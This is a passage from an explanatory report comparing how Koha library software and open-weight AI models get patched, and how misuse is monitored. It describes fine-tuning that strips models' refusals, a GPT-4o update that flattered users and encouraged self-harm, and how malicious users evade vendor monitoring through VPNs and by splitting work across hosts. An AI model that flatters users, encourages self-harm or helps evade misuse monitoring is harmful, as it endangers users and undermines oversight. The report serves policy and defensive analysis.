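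The most serious of these flaws also took the longest to fix. It affected features that let staff change many records at once by entering a search pattern. Koha ran part of that pattern as program code, so an attacker with a login could run commands on the server. Zero Day Initiative's *Koha Eval Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) credits Shukrulloh Raximov, apparently the researcher behind bug 41593. The Zero Day Initiative, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported it to Koha on 7 April, and the fix came out almost four months later.

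Some of the developers may have known about the problem for much longer. The flaw is bug 30233, and Koha numbers its bugs in order. Bug 37724 dates from August 2024, so someone must have opened bug 30233 before then, though the original report may have described something less serious. The repair was complicated. Cook explained in *Remote code execution in user-supplied regex*, a discussion of at least 158 comments, that it was spread across several patches.

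It is unclear whether AI tools contributed to the increase. Many of the flaws repeat one mistake in similar files. An AI system could search for that pattern quickly, but so could a person once the first example was public. Nobody mentioned AI in the discussion of bug 41593, and the notes for 26.05.02 credit no AI tool with finding a flaw, but researchers do not have to disclose their methods.

Koha Community said in its announcement of the late-August releases that monthly releases had been slipping into the following month, and that the developers had added a second August release to catch up.

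### How many libraries run old versions?

W3Techs, a company that surveys the software behind websites, publishes the only regular figures on Koha versions cited here. Its *Historical trends in the usage statistics of Koha versions for websites* (2026) puts versions 20 to 23 at about 66% of the sites W3Techs could classify on 8 October 2026 and lists no version newer than 24.

That cannot be true of Koha libraries in general, because ByWater alone moved most of its 1,700 or so Koha customers to 25.11 in April. The count includes only sites that show their version number, which Koha used to print in a hidden tag on every catalogue page. Cook proposed removing it in *Remove Koha version number from public generator metadata* (2024), and the developers did so in late 2024, in 24.11.00 and in updates to 24.05, 23.11, 23.05 and 22.11. A site that has installed any of these releases, or a later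 one, drops out of the count. Most of the sites that remain have probably not had an update since 2024.

The sample also seems to be tiny. All 11 percentages for 8 October match whole numbers divided by 56, and those numbers add up to 56. If W3Techs calculated the percentages this way, versions 20 to 23 account for 37 sites. The figures for October 2025 fit a total of 92 in the same way, so the group would have shrunk by more than a third in a year. This would happen if libraries were updating and dropping out of the sample, although some may have closed their sites or moved to another system.

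The remaining sites, however few, are in danger. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-11081 · Koha · Koha* (2025) describes a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10, which attackers can exploit without logging in, and recommends upgrading to 24.11.02 or later. Koha had already stopped displaying its version number by that release, so a site that still displays one has almost certainly missed that upgrade.

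The developers disagreed about removing the number. Cook argued that security experts advise against publishing it and that libraries' IT departments often ask for its removal. Druart saw "absolutely no gain" in removing it, because a short script could identify the version from other files on the site. Gass asked why they should remove something convenient in that case. Katrin Fischer, another developer, said her own IT security staff had asked her to take the number out. She added that the number could cause false alarms, since Koha did not reliably record which versions had fixed which CVEs.

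Victor Grousset, who had maintained an earlier version, thought even a weak obstacle was worth having. Without the version number, a search engine for internet-connected machines could not give an attacker a ready-made list of vulnerable libraries. After the change, a commenter named Michał pointed out that people could no longer easily see how quickly a country's libraries followed the community's updates. Michał suggested showing only the major version, which would have hidden whether a library had the latest patch but kept the broader statistics.

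Both sides had a point. Hiding the number does little to stop a determined attacker, and it makes patch delay considerably harder to study. It also makes it harder for the community to find the libraries that most need a reminder to upgrade.

Koha's own statistics do not fill the gap. Koha Wiki's *Hea* describes a service that collects anonymous data from libraries, including some of their settings and the number of patrons, items and past loans. Sharing is off by default, and libraries that turn it on are probably better maintained than average, because somebody there has at least gone through the administration menu. Hea therefore has roughly the opposite bias from W3Techs, whose figures mostly capture neglected sites.

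### Defending catalogues against bots

Patches do not help against the bots, or automated programs, that have been overloading library catalogues with traffic since early 2025. Many of these bots are apparently collecting text to train AI models. A catalogue is an easy target because every search creates a new page for the bot to fetch. Breeding noted in a September 2025 Information Today article that other bots scan websites for weaknesses that ransomware gangs could exploit.

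Libraries with hosted systems had the problem too. *Koha slowness caused by AI bots* (2025), from the Northeast Kansas Library System, reports that bots repeatedly overran ByWater's servers in March 2025 and slowed Koha down for customers. ByWater began moving all its customers behind Cloudflare, a service that filters traffic before it reaches a website. *Cloudflare Protection for Sierra ILS* reports that by mid-2025 ByWater had moved 60% of its Koha libraries and 95% of those using Aspen Discovery. The same page cites figures from Open Fifth, where some sites received more than a million requests a week, only a few thousand of them genuine.

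A library that runs its own server has to find its own defence against attacks. *Blocking Koha Attacks with Anubis* (2025) is an administrator's account of doing so. The administrator had been blocking attackers one by one until nearly 1,000 bots arrived in one week in July 2025 and made Koha very slow. The administrator then installed Anubis, a free program that makes each visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before it can load a page. The published instructions were written for a simpler setup than the library's, so the administrator had to adapt them.

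Koha's developers also built a defence into the software. Cook uploaded a first version in May 2025, on the day he opened *Add bot challenge (in Apache layer)* (2025), and the developers later added it to five versions of Koha, including 22.11. It is off by default, so it protects only libraries whose administrators know about it. One administrator cut off public access to the catalogue before finding the setting, and described the discovery in *Resolution*. Five days after the administrator turned it on, the catalogue was still working well.

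Other library systems have had the same trouble. Davis (2025), in *Problematic bot traffic*, asked fellow Evergreen administrators for advice and listed the measures people had tried, including blocking entire countries. Proprietary systems were no safer. On a forum for users of Clarivate's products, *Problems with web crawler/bot swarms (hosted sites)* describes a library whose Clarivate-hosted Sierra system had at least two severe incidents that each lasted more than a week. Clarivate was planning to introduce Cloudflare on its hosted systems in summer 2026, about a year after ByWater had moved most of its customers to it.

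### Are self-hosted libraries breached more often?

The best-known cyberattack on a library was the October 2023 ransomware attack on the British Library, which had a proprietary ILS. (Library Technology Guides gives the date as October 2024 in its 2026 report.) The library chose Alma as part of its recovery and finished installing it in January 2026, more than two years after the attack.

The British Library's old ILS does not seem to have let the attackers in. In a review published in 2024, the library traced the first detected intrusion to a remote-access server and named the lack of multi-factor authentication as a contributing factor. Ransomware also disrupted the Toronto Public Library in October 2023 and the Seattle Public Library in May 2024. In all three cases the damage extended well beyond the catalogue. An attacker who gets into a library's network through a stolen password can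 do great harm whether the ILS is open or proprietary.

The listing *koha-community Vulnerabilities* counted ten CVEs in Koha itself since 2018. Six had publicly available attack code, but none was in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. That is mildly reassuring, though a small library might never discover a break-in, or might not report one to anyone who keeps such a list.

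None of these cases shows that self-hosted libraries are breached more often than hosted ones. To find out, researchers would need to know how many libraries of each kind exist and how many of each have had a breach, including breaches that never made the news. They would also have to allow for size and budget, because a small library with no technical staff is vulnerable in other ways.

Hosted systems could be either more or less secure than self-hosted ones. A hosting company has a larger staff and can probably install an urgent fix sooner than a self-hosting library can. But a successful attack on the host could expose the patrons of hundreds of libraries, while an attack on a self-hosted server usually affects a single library or consortium.

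## What can be patched in an open-weight model, and by whom?

A deployed open-weight model has three layers. The first is serving software, such as the open-source programs vLLM and Ollama, which loads the weights and passes users' requests to them. The second, around the model, usually consists of filters and other safeguards, and permissions that determine which other programs the model can use. The third is the weights themselves, which produce the replies.

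Engineers can patch serving software much as they patch Koha, and a deployer can often correct its own filters and permissions within a day. The model's weights are much harder to fix.

| Layer | Who can find a fault | Who can fix it | How the fix reaches users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software | Anyone who reads or tests the code | The project's developers, or anyone able to write a patch | Each deployer or host installs a new version |
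| Safeguards and tool permissions | Mainly the deployer, from its own tests and logs | The deployer, or a host that runs the filters | The deployer or host changes its own settings, which helps nobody else |
| Weights | Anyone who can run the model | The developer, or a deployer able to fine-tune | Each deployer or host replaces the weights and repeats any fine-tuning |

*Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, lists vulnerability management, monitoring and content safeguards among the jobs a company takes on when it runs a model itself. A company that pays a host can leave the serving software to the host, as most American Koha libraries leave their servers to ByWater and its competitors.

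### Flaws in serving software

vLLM runs a model for many users at once, and its developers handle security flaws much as Koha's do. According to vLLM's *Vulnerability Management*, anyone who finds a flaw can report it privately through GitHub, the site where the project keeps its code. A small team works on a fix with the other developers, releases a new version and then publishes an advisory.

As with Koha, companies supply some of the team's members. Two of the four listed in August 2025 had Red Hat email addresses, and Red Hat sells products that include vLLM. That month, Sidhpurwala (2025) announced in *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project* that some organisations would get advance notice of flaws. At first only distributors of open-source operating systems qualified, so an ordinary company running vLLM would hear about a flaw when the public did. Koha libraries are in the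 same position unless their support company has someone in the project's security group.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories for software related to language models and found no type of programming mistake peculiar to language models. The most common weakness was code injection, in which an attacker's input runs as part of the program. SQL injection, the flaw behind Koha's bug 41593, was also in the top ten.

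Three vLLM flaws from 2026 indicate how often a deployer has to update. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* describes how an invalid image made vLLM return an error message that revealed a memory address. Combined with a second flaw, in an image decoder, this leak could let an attacker run code on the server. Version 0.14.1 fixed it.

Another flaw affected even administrators who had set vLLM to refuse program code supplied with a downloaded model. Two of vLLM's files ignored that setting until version 0.18.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*. In June, NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) described a way to attack a server by publishing a malicious model on Hugging Face. The attack worked only if the server ran Python, vLLM's programming language, in a mode that skips certain checks. Version 0.22.0 fixed the flaw.

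Deployers who get vLLM from a commercial supplier may wait longer for a fix. NVD received the record of the image flaw on 2 February 2026, and Red Hat was still adding fix notices for its own products on 29 June. If the numbers on Red Hat's fixed packages are timestamps, as they appear to be, the company built the fix for version 3.2 of its AI Inference Server on 27 February and the fix for version 3.3 on 25 June. Red Hat may have offered customers a workaround in the meantime. ByWater's customers face a similar uncertainty when the company holds back a Koha update for testing.

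Disclosure was slower for Ollama, a program that makes it easy to run a model on an ordinary computer. The security company Cyera found that a specially made model file could cause Ollama to read past the end of the file's data and into the server's memory, which might hold other users' conversations or the keys to other services. According to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the company reported the flaw on 2 February and had to send a reminder before Ollama's developers replied with a fix on 25 February.

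The developers asked Cyera to obtain the CVE. The next day, a Cyera researcher warned them that users would not know the update was urgent unless the developers labelled it as a security fix. Cyera applied to MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme, waited almost two months and then went to another organisation that assigns CVE identifiers. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), was published on 4 May, nearly ten weeks after the fix. The gap for Koha's bug 41593 was six weeks.

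### How many self-hosted servers are open to anyone?

Ollama has no built-in login, though users have been asking for one since October 2023, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026). In September 2024 a contributor offered working code for a password check. Ollama's founder turned it down, saying that deployers need many different kinds of login, and recommended handling logins with a proxy, a separate program that sits in front of Ollama. A proxy is reasonable for a company with network engineers, but a small organisation may never set one up. LeakIX, which scans the internet for insecure systems, calls the founder's decision negligent.

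Anyone who can reach an exposed Ollama server that has no login can exploit any new flaw in it. By contrast, an attacker needed a staff account to exploit bug 41593 in Koha.

Sources disagree about how the servers become exposed. Cyera states that Ollama accepts connections from other machines by default. The MITRE record states that it accepts connections only from its own computer until someone changes a setting, as does SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, which describes a joint scanning project with the internet-search company Censys. An employee might change the setting to let colleagues use the model, without realising that the whole internet can now reach it.

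Estimates of the number of exposed Ollama servers range from about 12,000 to 300,000, largely because the researchers counted different things. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a figure from Shodan, a similar search engine, and a year-long count by Xu and colleagues.

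| Source | Method | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | FOFA's index on 20 April 2025 | 155,423 |
| SentinelLABS | Repeated scans over 293 days | 175,108 seen at least once, about 23,000 of them persistent |
| Xu and colleagues, cited by Elzer and colleagues | Cumulative count over 362 days | 152,137 |
| Shodan, cited by Elzer and colleagues | Search in 2026 | Nearly 20,000 |
| LeakIX | Scan in February 2026 | 12,269 |
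| Cyera | Estimate in May 2026, with no method given | About 300,000 |

The cumulative totals include servers that were online only briefly. SentinelLABS saw 36% of its hosts just once. The LeakIX and Shodan figures are closer to a count of servers reachable at one time, and they are not far from the size of SentinelLABS's persistent group. This suggests that tens of thousands of servers, not hundreds of thousands, are exposed at any moment.

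FOFA's much larger number is harder to explain, though a search engine's index can include machines that have since gone offline. Hou and colleagues counted 320,102 services across 15 tools, some of which, such as Jupyter Notebook, have many uses besides running language models. They also found that 6,206 services under a single web domain shared two internet addresses, so there must be far fewer separate deployers than services.

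Hou and colleagues then tested samples of servers to see which would answer a request without a login. They got answers from 309 of 384 Ollama servers (80%) and 10 of 362 vLLM servers (3%). Some vLLM servers may have failed to answer for reasons other than better protection, but the difference is large enough to suggest that default settings and the kind of user matter a great deal.

LeakIX's scan also gives a rare measure of patching. About 1,000 of the 12,269 servers it found, or 8%, were running versions with a known flaw from 2024 that could give an attacker complete control. Servers left open to the internet are probably worse maintained than average, so the share among all Ollama users may be lower, but a scan like this can't reach servers behind company firewalls to check.

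Attackers look for exposed servers. Elzer and colleagues set up four decoys that imitated Ollama but had no model behind them, two in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two on a university network. Between 29 June and 20 September 2026, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% of these were only queries about which models or software version the server had, and some came from legitimate research scanners. But 3,983 requests were attempts to download, create, copy out or delete models. Some visitors also tried to read password files or install cryptocurrency-mining software. Decoys cannot show how often such attacks succeed on real servers.

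Some companies may not know which servers they have to patch. Palo Alto Networks' *Why Self-Managed AI Models Are Blind Spots* (2025) points out that any developer can install a model on a virtual machine without telling the IT department. Palo Alto Networks sells software that finds such models, but the problem is plausible. A library is unlikely to overlook its own Koha server, because the whole staff uses it.

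### Filters and permissions around the model

Suppose a library has an AI assistant that can tell patrons when their books are due. The model can reach the loan records only by sending a request to an ordinary program, which looks up the answer and passes it back. If that program can read only the record of the patron who has logged in, no cleverly worded question will make the assistant reveal someone else's loans. If the library finds it has given the program too much access, it can correct the permission the same day without changing the model's weights.

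Filters work in a similar way. They check questions before the model receives them, or replies before the patron does, and the deployer can add a new rule whenever it notices a problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that anyone who has the weights can switch such filters off. This makes them weak protection against deliberate misuse, but a library has no reason to disable its own filter, and the institute considers filters useful for preventing accidental harm and as a safeguard that honest deployers can build into their products.

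These fixes do not spread by themselves. If two libraries give their assistants too much access, each has to discover the mistake on its own, unless a hosting company manages the settings for both. Some filters are also AI models, and their weights are as hard to correct as those of the model they protect.

Permissions matter more when a model can do more than write text. SentinelLABS found that over 48% of the Ollama hosts it observed advertised tool calling, which lets a model ask other programs to act. Advertising this ability doesn't mean that the owner had connected any tools. Where an owner had, a stranger who reached an unprotected server might be able to use them to read files or change records. SentinelLABS considers this combination of connected tools and an unprotected server the most serious risk it found.

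### Why weights are harder to fix

A programmer can fix an SQL injection flaw in Koha by finding and rewriting the lines of code that cause it. But if a model gives dangerous advice to a patron who mentions self-harm, the reply comes from the same billions of numbers that produce its good answers, and nobody knows which few to change.

The usual remedy is more training on examples of better replies. This adjusts many weights at once and can alter answers unrelated to the fault. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that models rarely lose learned knowledge completely, and that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken their safeguards. A developer can reduce the first problem by filtering the training data, but only before training the model.

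Developers of closed models also struggle to correct behaviour, but they can at least undo a bad change for everyone. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can stop offering a faulty open-weight model and publish a safer replacement, which the UK AI Security Institute suggests will at least slow the faulty model's spread.

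Koha's developers cannot recall old copies either, and some libraries run unsupported versions for years. But a library that customises Koha can often still use the community's fixes. When a fix conflicts with the library's own changes, a programmer can read both and work out how to combine them.

Fine-tuning an open-weight model makes one set of changes to its original weights, and the developer's safer version makes another set of changes to the same weights. A deployer can sometimes combine the two, but has to test the result because no one can predict how it will behave.

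Many models have also been modified by several parties. One company may fine-tune a model, and another may compress the result and publish it under a new name. A deployer that downloads the compressed version may not know which original model it came from, so it could miss the announcement of a safer version.

### Is there a public list of model faults?

Deployers can learn from a CVE which versions of a program to replace. The MITRE record for the Ollama flaw, for example, covers every version before 0.17.1.

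Model weights do not seem to have a register of faults as well established as CVE. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue that Elzer and colleagues used to classify the attacks on their decoys, but it covers techniques for attacking AI systems rather than faults in specific model versions. Projects such as the AI Incident Database and the AI Vulnerability Database collect reports of AI failures, some of them about named models, but they do not appear to play the same role in routine maintenance as CVEs.

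Such a register would be difficult to design. A given version of Koha either contains an SQL injection flaw or does not, but a model might give a harmful reply once in 200 attempts, and only to questions phrased in a certain way. Fine-tuning might also have removed the fault from one copy and made it worse in another. An entry for the original model could warn the owners of fine-tuned copies, but they would have to test their copies to find out whether the warning applied, so the most useful part of the entry might be a set of test questions.

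The register could be useful without covering every model. SentinelLABS found that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were consistently the three most common model families on the servers it scanned. A few good entries could therefore reach a large share of deployers, if those deployers knew what their models descended from.

### A worked example

Imagine that a library has fine-tuned version 1 of an open-weight model on 2,000 past questions from patrons, with answers from its staff. The model now answers questions about renewals, fines and reservations in the library's own style. The developer then releases version 1.1, which responds more safely to people who mention self-harm. The library has four choices:

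- **Keep version 1 and add a filter.** The filter looks for messages about self-harm and replies with the number of a crisis line. This is quick and cheap, but the filter may miss a message that is phrased indirectly.
- **Use version 1.1 without fine-tuning.** The library gets the developer's improvement intact and sends its loan rules along with each question. It loses whatever else the model learned from the 2,000 examples.
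- **Fine-tune version 1.1 on the same examples.** This works only if someone kept the examples and the training settings. The training could also weaken the improvement that was the reason for the update.
- **Add the old changes to the new weights.** Some fine-tuning methods store their changes in a small separate file. If version 1.1 has the same internal structure, the library can try combining the two in minutes, but the result may behave unpredictably.

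With any of the last three, the library has to check that answers about loans and fines are still correct and that the assistant now behaves more safely. If the assistant looks up patron records, staff also need to check that its requests are still in a format the other program accepts.

The computing is probably the cheaper part. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that fully fine-tuning a model with 405 billion parameters takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, about eight times as much as running it at one byte per parameter. At the same ratio, a model with 8 billion parameters, which may be large enough for this job, would need about 64 gigabytes. Methods that train only a small part of the model need less. One Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 in early 2025, but a library could rent one by the hour.

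Staff time is harder to save. If the library has 300 test questions and a librarian takes two minutes to compare the old and new answers to each, one round of testing takes 10 hours. Testing four updates a year would take 40 hours, or about five working days, even if every update passed the first time. By the rough estimate given earlier, ByWater spends only about seven days of staff time a year in total on each Koha customer.

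The table compares this update with the alternatives:

| | Koha security fix | Closed model | Fine-tuned open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the fix | Koha's developers | The vendor | The model's developer |
| Who installs it | The library or its host | The vendor, possibly overnight | The library or its host |
| What the library must redo | Usually nothing, unless it has changed the same code | Usually nothing | The fine-tuning |
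| What may change | Mostly the features that use the changed code | Any answer | Any answer |
| Whether the library can wait | Yes | Only if the vendor offers the old version | Yes |

Koha updates can go wrong too, as the fault in the unborrowed-items report showed. But a tester who knows which file the developers changed can start there. A library can also install a single Koha patch without changing the rest of the system, while version 1.1 of a model replaces the whole model.

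The fix is easiest for the library with the closed model, whose patrons get safer replies the next morning without any work by the staff. But to be sure that the answers about fines are still right, the library has to run the same 300 questions, and it may not know that there has been an update.

A library with a fine-tuned model is in a similar position to the Horowhenua Library Trust with its customised copy of Koha. Skipping one update is easy, and the library may reasonably decide that a filter is enough. By the time it wants to upgrade, the person who fine-tuned the model may have left and the training examples may be out of date.

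Paying a host would help less than it does with Koha, where one round of testing serves hundreds of similar systems. If each library had its own fine-tuned model, the host would have to retrain and test each one separately. Libraries could avoid this by sharing one fine-tuned model, as PINES members share one Evergreen system. Each library would keep its opening hours and loan rules in a database that the model searches, so changing them would not require retraining.

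### When it helps that nobody can update the model

A deployer that runs its own copy of a model gets no automatic fixes, but it is also protected from unwanted changes. Solaiman and colleagues point out that an organisation hosting a model on its own hardware can be sure the version stays the same, while a model behind an API can change without notice. Many vendors let API customers stay on a fixed version for a while, but they decide when to withdraw it.

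OpenAI used the same control to reverse the bad GPT-4o update for everyone as it had used to install it. A company running its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept the version it had tested until it chose to change. The weights would stay the same, though replies would still vary somewhat, since models usually generate words partly at random and updates to the serving software can have small effects.

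This is most valuable where testing is expensive, as in a hospital or a bank. Like ByWater's delayed Koha upgrades, it spares users some new faults but leaves them with some old ones for longer. A deployer that uses an inference company has less protection because the host can stop offering a version. The deployer can still keep a copy of the weights and run it elsewhere.

A deployer also does not have to wait for the developer. If the library's model keeps giving wrong advice about interlibrary loans, the library can add a filter, or write 50 correct examples and train the model on them. Few libraries have staff who can do this training, but a support company could do it for them, just as ByWater's programmers write patches for Koha.

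Other libraries would not automatically benefit from that work. When Koha's developers accept a patch from one library, the others get it with a later release. The developer of an open-weight model might never see the library's 50 examples, and if it did, it would still have to train a new version before anyone else could use the correction.

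## Who watches for misuse when the developer cannot see the model in use?

When an attacker breaks into a badly maintained library system, the main victims are the library and its patrons, although the attacker can also use the hijacked server against other computers. The library may lose its catalogue for weeks, and it has to answer to the patrons whose records it failed to protect. It therefore has good reasons to install the next patch, even if it has nobody free to do it.

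A misused AI model can harm people who have never heard of the deployer. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes a criminal operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation. OpenAI banned accounts and blocked new registrations in August 2026. The victims had no dealings with OpenAI and may not have known AI was involved.

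The deployer may be the one misusing the model. A library does not want to steal its own patrons' records, whereas a gang might download an open-weight model to commit fraud. The chance of stopping misuse therefore depends on whether anyone who can see it wants to stop it.

### Careless deployers, malicious users and malicious deployers

A careless deployer is the easiest to help. Suppose a travel company fine-tunes an open-weight model on its booking records and accidentally weakens the model's refusals. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn that standard tests often miss such a change. The company does not want its assistant to give customers dangerous advice, so it will probably use a safety filter if someone provides a good one.

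Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on a 2024 workshop with GitHub, calls this reckless use and distinguishes it from deliberate misuse. It suggests that developers provide instructions and tools, such as Meta's Llama Guard, a free model that helps deployers filter content. The travel company is much like a library with an unpatched server, since both lack time and skill more than motive.

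An honest deployer can also have a malicious user. If a company offers a writing assistant and one customer uses it to produce scam messages, the company can check its logs, add a filter and close the account. It has less reason to act than a library does, because the victims are strangers and the scammer may be a paying customer. It also has less evidence than a large vendor, which can compare activity across millions of accounts. Some deployers do not know they have such users. For example, an Ollama server left open to the internet may answer strangers' requests and keep no record of them.

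When the deployer is malicious, nobody who can see the model in use wants to stop the misuse. The deployer can delete the logs and disable the safeguards, or download a copy of the model with the safeguards already disabled. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

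Licences that forbid harmful uses do little to stop such a deployer. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence explicitly prohibited. Those who can still intervene are outsiders, such as police, banks that block suspicious transfers and social media companies that remove fake accounts. They deal with the effects of misuse and may never learn which model the deployer used.

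### What vendors of closed models can see and do

A vendor's filters can stop individual requests, and its logs let investigators search past activity and link accounts that belong to the same group. The vendor can then ban the accounts, give evidence to the authorities and use what it has learned to improve the filters.

*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an investigation that began with some AI-written social media posts and uncovered a much larger operation. The accounts came from Russia and promoted the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an expert community in Israel. Its website contained copied academic work under the wrong names and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts and thought the campaign had reached only small audiences.

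Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a longer collection of cases, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and companies that sell spyware. Some ran a network of fake dating apps, while others built surveillance systems to identify and monitor dissidents. Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026) highlights an operation linked to Iran that used Claude to help target US naval forces.

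A vendor can also withhold a model's riskiest abilities from most customers, which a developer cannot do once it has published the model's weights. When OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, it planned to let only a limited group of testers use the model's full hacking ability, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026).

### What vendors miss

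Determined users can get around a vendor's controls. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the people promoting the Burke Institute used VPNs to hide their location. Another Russian group did the same. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes that group and an Iranian one.

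The second Russian group ran a fake research centre aimed at Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create campaign material. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. Those reports gave OpenAI an unusually good view of the operation, but a propaganda filter might not have flagged them. The operators also had an incentive to exaggerate their successes in them.

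Bans often come late. The Iranian group had placed almost 100 articles under false names by the time OpenAI announced that it had closed the accounts, and closing them did not remove the articles.

These publications also don't show how much misuse the vendors missed. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and describes them as atypical. They involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one, a case of illicit distillation (using one model's replies to train another without permission), involved its more powerful Fable or Mythos-class models. Stronger safeguards may have kept other attackers away from those models, or Anthropic may have failed to detect them.

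Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models because dedicated teams watch for and block them. The threat reports show that some attackers, including groups with probable state backing, use closed models anyway. But the reports cannot show how many others have already moved to open-weight models, where no vendor would see them.

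### What a hosting company can still do

A company that runs an open-weight model for others can record and filter requests much as a vendor does, but a malicious customer has somewhere else to go:

| Measure | Vendor of a closed model | Host of an open-weight model | Once a deployer has a private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect several accounts to one group | Yes, across all its customers | Only among its own customers | Nobody can |
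| Ban a malicious customer | Yes, though the customer may try to open a new account | Yes, but the customer can use another host or download the weights | Nobody can ban the deployer |
| Reserve risky abilities for approved customers | Yes | Only on its own service | Nobody can |
| Tell the authorities about misuse | Yes | Yes | Only the deployer, or someone who notices the effects |

Competition may make hosts less strict. Many hosts offer the same open-weight models, so one that questions its customers closely could lose business to one that does not. A host may also promise not to store requests, because many honest companies want confidentiality. Such a host can still filter each message as it arrives, but it cannot later investigate a pattern that emerged over several months.

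A customer who divides work among several hosts is even harder to detect. If a criminal asks one host to write a fake police letter and another to translate it, each may see too little to be suspicious. Hosts could share information about banned customers, but they would need reliable ways to identify those customers, and honest customers might object.

Websites that distribute models can also refuse to carry versions that people have modified for abuse, such as image models tailored to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. This makes such models harder for casual users to find, though someone can usually upload the file elsewhere.

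### Why libraries might prefer that nobody watches

Librarians have long regarded what people read as confidential. The American Library Association's *Code of Ethics* commits them to protecting the privacy of what each user looks for and borrows. Koha lets a library erase the link between a patron and a book once the patron returns it. The library then cannot find out who borrowed the book, and neither can a hacker, a curious employee or the police.

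Governments sometimes ask for library records. In 2005 the FBI demanded information about computer use from Library Connection, a non-profit that ran a shared catalogue for more than two dozen libraries in Connecticut. It also forbade the staff to tell anyone. Four librarians challenged the order in court, and the FBI dropped its demand the following year. It is convenient for a government to seek information from an organisation that holds records for many libraries, or from an AI vendor that holds millions of users' conversations.

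Questions to an AI assistant can reveal more about a patron than loan records do. A patron who asks how to hide a bank account from a violent partner discloses more than one who borrows a book on divorce, perhaps only out of curiosity. The developer's inability to see the model in use is an advantage for a library that runs an open-weight model on its own server, because the library can keep such a question from any vendor and delete it that evening.

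The case for privacy is weaker when a model can do more than provide information. Libraries accept that someone might borrow a chemistry book for a bad purpose, partly because the reader still has to do everything else. An AI agent can do some of that work, for example by searching a company's network for weaknesses.

Monitoring can sometimes protect privacy too. Anthropic disrupted some customers' use of Claude to help spy on dissidents. If those customers had used a private copy of an open-weight model, no vendor would have noticed the spying.

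A deployer could check each message automatically, keep the few conversations its filter flagged and delete the rest after a day. Most patrons would then leave little trace. But the deployer would probably miss schemes that look harmless one message at a time, and if the filter flagged every question about domestic violence, the deployer would keep the conversations that most need protection.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

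A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to do most of its work to prevent misuse before release. Attackers can fine-tune away a model's refusals, and the UK AI Security Institute warned in 2025 that it could take people only minutes to undo even methods designed to resist this. The institute considers filtering the training data one of the most important measures. If a model has never learned about a dangerous subject, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning instead of unlocking what it already knows.

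The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues from the institute, the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological threats. To find that material, they searched for suspicious terms and could then have a small AI model judge the documents containing them. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

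The researchers then acted as attackers and trained the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The UK AI Security Institute reports that filtering was more than ten times as effective against this as defences added after training, and that it did not significantly harm the models' other abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or a search tool retrieved it, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search the web.

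Later results were mixed. Anthropic also found that filtering could reduce harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but Casper and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss did not work. They conclude that filtering can have a lasting effect when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It seems to work less well on narrow scientific topics or general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

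### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the tasks it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for good results. It kept the model's general coding skills.

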